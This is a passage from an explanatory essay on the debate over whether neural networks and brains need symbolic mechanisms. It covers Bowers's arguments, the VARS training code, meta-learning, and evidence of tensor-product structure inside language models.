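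There is better evidence of a suitable mechanism for Davis's delay lines. Bowers cites findings that changes in myelin help signals from different neurons arrive together, and that blocking myelin production impairs some kinds of learning. He also points out that Davis's model had required learnable delays. But myelin changes slowly, while a reader must assign the letters of a new word to their places in a fraction of a second. At most, learned delays could be part of the circuitry already in place for doing this.

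Charles Gallistel proposed that memories are stored in molecules inside neurons. He and Peter Balsam admitted that the biggest obstacle to accepting symbolic storage may be "our inability to imagine" what it would look like in cells and molecules. Even if a molecule could store a value, another process would have to link that value to a role.

Dedicated circuits would be the least unusual solution, since brains have specialized regions, but specialization doesn't imply context-independent codes. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, divide binding among several brain regions. In their account, the posterior cortex represents small combinations of features in overlapping distributed codes, which also support generalization to new stimuli.

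Recordings from neurons give more direct evidence about the kind of code the brain uses. In their exchange with Botvinick and Plaut, Bowers, Damian and Davis pointed out that studies reporting neurons for particular items in particular positions had often also reported neurons that respond to an item in any position, and others that respond to a position whatever the item. A symbolic system needs these last two kinds of neurons and a mechanism that binds items to positions. An experiment could test a proposed mechanism, such as the timing of the neurons' firing, by disrupting it. If that mechanism binds letters to their positions, people should still remember which letters they saw but forget their order.

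### Objects in new places

In his 2017 article, Bowers also argued that convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition networks of the time, could not learn to recognize an object in one place and then recognize it in another. The claim was surprising because a convolutional network applies each filter, a small set of weights, across the whole image. But when an object moves, the pattern of filter responses moves with it. Later layers often have separate weights for each position, so they may not treat the shifted pattern as the same object.

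Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained seven networks on small images at the left edge of a larger canvas, then tested them with the images moved elsewhere. Of the networks trained from scratch, only DenseNet-121 did well on most sets of images. In a follow-up with handwritten letters, a network called VGG16 scored about 5% across the canvas without pretraining, near the chance level of 3.8%. It scored 84% when it first learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then learned the letters in one place. Pretraining on simple images scattered across the canvas often worked too.

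The 2017 claim was therefore right about most untrained networks, but it was poor evidence that recognizing objects in new places requires symbols. Biscione and Bowers called what the pretrained networks did "a weak form of combinatorial generalization". This ability was also fragile, as networks that had learned to recognize a set of three-dimensional objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy fell to about 80% after more training on the same objects in one place.

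How well a network recognized items in new places depended heavily on its training. When Biscione and Bowers trained VGG16 on the letters T to Z only in the upper right of the canvas, and A to S only in the rest, it recognized each letter only in the places used in training. This is close to the test that Botvinick and Plaut's model failed. The successful networks had first been trained on every training item in every place, and then on a new item in one place. People arrive at a memory experiment with similar preparation, which gives some support to Botvinick and Plaut's complaint about unequal training. However, the same preparation might not be enough for their model to pass. A new object shares lines and edges with familiar ones, but each letter in the memory model had its own input unit, so a new letter would start with untrained weights.

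Weight sharing can handle even inputs without such overlap. Mitchell and Bowers gave their five-digit network a single filter to use at every position, so what it learned from the first four digits also applied to the fifth, and it copied every odd number correctly. The ordinary network could compute every function that this one could. The constraint helped by ruling out rules that treat the last digit differently.

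Mitchell and Bowers also applied the idea to the infants' syllables. For each syllable, their network had three input units showing whether it came first, second or third. In "wo fe wo", "wo" has the pattern 101 and "fe" has 010. A filter that detects 101 finds any syllable that comes both first and last, and because all syllables share the filter, it works for syllables that never occurred in training. The convolutional network classified all the new sequences correctly, while an ordinary network scored 45%, about chance.

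These networks generalized outside their training space without variable binding. The digit network even kept a separate input unit for each position, the kind of code that Bowers had blamed for the failures of PDP models. His 2017 premise that networks need symbolic machinery for such generalization is therefore too strong. Mitchell and Bowers see rules with variables and shared weights as two ways of meeting the same requirement, that a system treat all positions, or all words, alike. They doubt that brains use this form of convolution. They also had to decide in advance what should count as alike, choosing positions for the digits and words for the syllables, whereas a person can do both tasks without being redesigned.

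## Whether ordinary networks can learn symbolic generalization

Mitchell and Bowers got their networks to generalize by deciding which weights the network should share. In an earlier paper, *Training neural networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalization*, Ivan Vankov and Bowers instead changed what the network had to output. They used conventional networks, which learn only by changing connection weights and have no part built for symbols, and trained each one to output a symbolic description of its input alongside its main task. They tested whether this improved combinatorial generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements.

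In 2018, Barrett and colleagues had already found a hint that it might. They trained networks on visual puzzles like those in IQ tests, and the networks improved when they also had to output which features made an answer correct. But the networks still did "strikingly poorly" on the puzzles that most required new combinations.

### How VARS encodes a sentence

Vankov and Bowers called their output code the "vectors approach to representing symbols", or VARS. It is a fixed-length list of numbers, so an ordinary output layer can produce it. One part of the list is a set of slots, each of which can hold the code for any symbol. The other part is a set of square grids called binding matrices, one for each argument a relation can take. "Loves" has two arguments, the lover and the person loved, so it needs two matrices.

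Suppose that John is in slot 3, Mary in slot 2 and "loves" in slot 4. In each matrix, the row gives the slot of the relation and the column gives the slot of whatever fills the argument. "John loves Mary" therefore activates row 4, column 3 of the first matrix and row 4, column 2 of the second. With four slots, the fourth rows look like this, and every other entry is 0:

A₁, row 4 = (0, 0, 1, 0)
A₂, row 4 = (0, 1, 0, 0)

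To represent "Mary loves John", the scheme leaves the three symbols where they are and swaps these two rows. John has the same code whether he is the lover or the loved, which is the context independence that Bowers asked for in 2017. The scheme can also hold two copies of a word in different slots, or make one relation an argument of another, as in "Peter knows that John loves Mary".

A network could turn the slots into position codes by always putting the lover in slot 1. Vankov and Bowers prevented this by assigning symbols to slots at random on every trial, with an extra input that specified which slot to use. Each symbol appeared in every slot during training, so its slot did not indicate its role.

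### The two simulations

The first simulation used a short-term memory task that Kriete and colleagues had devised in 2013. The network receives three words in sequence, each with a role, such as DOG-SUBJECT, EAT-VERB and STEAK-PATIENT (the patient is the thing acted on). It then receives one role as a cue and has to output the matching word. Any of the ten words could have any role. Training left out every sequence in which one particular word had one particular role, for instance "dog" as subject, and the test used those sequences. Kriete and colleagues had found that a simple recurrent network failed such a test, while a network with circuits designed for symbolic processing succeeded.

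Vankov and Bowers used a standard LSTM, which scored 30% on the main task without VARS. With VARS it scored 74%, which is comparable to the specialized network's score. The VARS output was correct 93% of the time.

In the second simulation, a convolutional network received images of three colored shapes, one above another. Two of them shared a color or a shape, and the network had to report the position of the odd one out. Green objects appeared in training but were never the odd one out, whereas in the test the odd one out was always green. The VARS output represented which object differed from the other two, for example different-from(top, (middle, bottom)).

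| Network | Accuracy when the odd object was green |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 29% |
| VGG16, pretrained on photographs | 24% |
| Convolutional network with VARS but no binding | 34% |
| Convolutional network with full VARS | 99% |

In the no-binding version, the network still had to put "top", "middle" and "bottom" into randomly chosen slots, but the "different-from" relation and its bindings were missing. It learned to do this perfectly, but its score on the main task stayed near the 33% expected from guessing. The benefit of full VARS therefore didn't come merely from having more outputs or from shuffling symbols among slots.

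Vankov and Bowers concluded that the gain came from encoding symbolic structure, but their control removes more than that structure. Without the relation, the three symbols are the same for every picture, so the network can produce them from the slot instructions without using the image. The full target contains the answer to the main task, in a format that changes from trial to trial. A better control would make the network output the answer in a scrambled code with no symbolic structure. Until someone runs it, the gain could come from the symbolic structure or from producing the same answer in many formats.

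The first simulation has other weaknesses. The network with VARS received slot instructions that the plain network did not, and there was no version without binding. Vankov and Bowers also used accuracy on the test items to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the scores. When they trained the plain network for the maximum time, it scored 27%, so it had not failed for lack of training, but they reported no such check for the network with VARS. In the second simulation they trained every network for the same fixed time, so its result is more reliable.

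Both tasks are tiny, and in both the experimenter supplies the symbolic analysis as a training target. A child who hears "John loves Mary" gets no binding matrix showing who loves whom. The simulations show that a conventional network can learn to generalize in this way when its training targets already encode the symbolic structure.

Vankov and Bowers concluded that their results "undermine one of the motivations" for dedicated symbolic mechanisms, the belief that networks can't do such tasks without them. They did not think they had ruled out symbolic theories of mind. The brain might have other reasons to use dedicated mechanisms, and language and analogy remained serious challenges for conventional networks. Even a network that generalized as well as people might not do it the way people do.

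### Practice at generalizing

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose LSTMs had failed on commands such as "run left" in 2018, published a less explicit remedy in 2023. They used meta-learning, in which a network practices on many small tasks, each with its own study examples and test questions. In the version relevant here, the weights θ are the same for every task, and the study examples Dₖ enter as part of the input:

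answer = f_θ(question, Dₖ)

In one task, the network might see that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, and then have to interpret "wif fep". The words have new meanings in the next task, so memorizing the old ones doesn't help. The network has to learn how to work out meanings from examples and combine them. The random slots in VARS similarly stop the network from tying an item to one place.

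Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the connectionist case in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They point out that meta-learning leaves the architecture unchanged and that the networks still rely on distributed representations and gradual weight changes. They add that people often use shortcuts when they combine rules, and that meta-trained networks match the resulting variety of answers better than purely symbolic models do. But the experimenter still has to choose practice tasks that reward combination.

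Griffiths and colleagues consider three abilities that earlier writers treated as evidence of symbols in the mind. One is compositionality, which allows anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" to also understand "cats chase dogs". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it central to the debate in 1988. Griffiths and colleagues accept that newer architectures alone did not give networks this ability, because networks trained only on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically. Large language models do better, and can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for instance by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.

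Another is productivity, the ability to produce and understand unfamiliar structures. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Networks often fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on, but people also lose track of deeply nested sentences.

Griffiths and colleagues concede the most about inductive biases, the assumptions that make a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. People learn language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions and are much less impressive when limited to the amount a person gets. Griffiths and colleagues respond that pretraining and meta-learning can give a network biases it lacked at the start.

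Griffiths and colleagues then use David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process by which it solves it. Grammar and logic may describe the problem well even if the process in people's heads is closer to a neural network. They argue that because networks now show the behavior that used to count as evidence for a symbolic process, defenders of such a process need new evidence. They propose tests that compare people and machines fairly, more study of what happens inside networks, training on the kind of input children get, and models that predict people's errors and reaction times.

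This is a strong objection to inferring a symbolic mechanism from an ability, as Bowers did in 2017, but a weaker one to his claim about the training space. Training on trillions of words exposes a model to most common words in nearly every grammatical role, so even a very unusual sentence is usually a new combination inside the training space. Botvinick and Plaut's 2006 memory model could already handle new lists of that kind.

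Griffiths and colleagues also acknowledge that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can be seen as performing a basic operation of symbolic computing, because information at one position can direct the model to information at another. They group it with networks that have an external memory, such as the one Bowers cited in 2017. A symbolic theorist could therefore reply that the successful networks have some of the mechanisms Bowers said they needed.

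### Symbolic structure inside language models

The networks' internal codes might settle the matter if behavior can't. Thomas McCoy, another coauthor of "Whither symbols", looked for symbolic structure in these codes with Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 proposed tensor products as a way to encode such structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks develop codes of this form without being designed to.

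A tensor product multiplies every number in an item's code by every number in the code for its role. Take "cats chase dogs", and leave out the verb for simplicity. Let cats be (1, 2) and dogs be (3, 1). Adding the two gives (4, 3), whichever animal does the chasing. Now let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Each pairing becomes a small table, written here with a semicolon between rows, and the tables add up:

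cats as subject + dogs as object = [1 0; 2 0] + [0 3; 0 1] = [1 3; 2 1]
dogs as subject + cats as object = [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 2] = [3 1; 1 2]

The sums now differ, and anyone who knows the role codes can recover which item has which role. For items fᵢ and roles rᵢ, the full formula is

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's own internal code, E.

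McCoy and colleagues trained a model of this form to imitate a network's codes, then gave the imitations to the rest of the network to see if it still produced the right output. They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, and 97.3% in the other. A scheme that ignored order did badly. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its neighbors did worse than the position scheme, even though it had 729 roles and the position scheme had only 21, so success didn't depend simply on the number of roles.

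They then replaced the codes for the input at every layer of GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. They also edited the codes. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for "polite" as a description of the object and added the code for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred about 90% of the time. These results are causal evidence that the model uses the structure. Such evidence was often missing for selective single units.

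Another of their experiments bears most directly on Bowers's complaint about codes like D-in-position-1. McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairings from the imitation but not from the network. For instance, the imitation might never be trained on C in third position, and would have to predict the network's code for it from C in other positions and other letters in third position. It usually did far better than chance, but not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic. If the network had learned an unrelated code for every pairing, the imitation would have had no basis for these predictions.

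Others have looked for the steps of a symbolic computation, and Yang et al. describe three in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Early layers turn words into abstract variables based on how the words relate, middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and late layers retrieve the word that variable stands for. Given the infants' syllables "wo fe", a model would represent them as A B, predict A because earlier sequences had the form A B A, and retrieve "wo". *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* reports related findings in small networks trained on tasks that depend on a hidden number.

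### Refutation or implementation

These findings count against the PDP claim that cognition works without symbols, at least if language models are a guide to cognition. They also count against the idea that a network needs built-in symbolic parts, since McCoy and colleagues found the structure in recurrent networks and even in simple layered ones, which must have learned it. Bowers's 2017 article linked the need for symbols to the need for special machinery, but the evidence now supports only the need for symbols.

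McCoy and colleagues favor Smolensky's position that networks approximate symbol systems without quite becoming them. They reject both the view that networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that successful networks simply implement a symbol system. In one experiment, they trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's internal representation of the period at the end. The network succeeded 71% of the time with real representations and 96% of the time with tensor-product imitations, even though it had trained only on real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real representation is a noisy version of a symbolic structure. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) likewise argues that language models draw on both traditions.

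It is harder to decide whether a tensor product is symbolic in Bowers's sense. In the example above, "cats" as subject fills only the first column and "cats" as object only the second, so the two patterns share no active numbers. What a network learns about one pattern need not carry over to the other. Bowers raised the same objection about the two Ds in DOG and GOD. Both patterns are built from the same code for "cats", and a suitable readout can recover it, but the rest of the network has to learn that readout. Role codes in real networks may overlap more than these do. Vankov and Bowers noted that Hummel, who favors synchronized firing, had criticized tensor products.

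The method is also limited because the experimenters choose the roles in advance, much as Vankov and Bowers chose the symbols. Even a good imitation describes only the finished code, not how the network computes it.

A symbolic code doesn't guarantee symbolic generalization either. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network might develop well-structured codes only for the pairings in its training data. Its codes would then look compositional to a researcher, but the network would still fail outside its training space. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, found a similar gap in language models, which reliably formed compositional representations of adjectives with nouns but did not consistently succeed at tasks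 that required them. The training-space argument is about what networks can do with new inputs, so Bowers could accept all the evidence of symbolic codes and still ask for tests outside the training space.

### Bowers's later work

Bowers's group has continued to run such tests on images. In studies from 2020 and 2022, Milton Montero, Bowers and others found that networks designed to represent properties such as shape and color separately still failed on new combinations of them. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) reports more success with Slot Attention, a network that divides an image into objects and reconstructs each one. The researchers withheld half the colors of a pill-shaped object during training. On the missing combinations, Slot Attention's reconstruction error was 9.8, compared with 180 for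 an ordinary image-reconstruction network. Errors below 20 are usually invisible to the eye.

Slot Attention did worse when drawing a heart at angles it had not seen. Montero and colleagues suspected that the dip in a tilted heart was a new local feature, so they built a set of shapes made only of straight lines and right angles. A simplified version of the network could then draw familiar shapes at new angles, and even some new shapes. But when a classifier used the network's internal codes to name the shapes, its accuracy fell from 98% to 50% on the withheld combinations. The researchers ran most of the tests on a single trained network, so the exact figures may not be typical.

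Montero and colleagues concluded that separate, discrete codes for an object's properties are "likely only needed for higher-level cognitive tasks", such as reasoning and planning. Bowers gave symbols a broader role in 2017, when he counted recognizing an object in a new place among the tasks that showed the limits of non-symbolic networks.

On language, Bowers now argues mainly about what a learner must start with. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), he argues that the success of networks doesn't show that children need no innate knowledge of language, because networks and children differ too much in their training and learning resources. Botvinick and Plaut made a similar complaint about unequal training in 2009, when their own network failed. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell add that language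 models often learn languages with unnatural structures as easily as real ones, and conclude that the models lack biases that help people acquire language.

Neither argument depends on whether language models contain symbols. A model could bind words to roles as Bowers proposed in 2017 and still fail his current test, if it needed far more text than a child or learned unnatural languages as easily as natural ones. Griffiths and colleagues also say that today's language models learn from implausible amounts of data. They expect training on more childlike input to show whether networks can acquire the right biases, while Bowers thinks that people are born with some of them.
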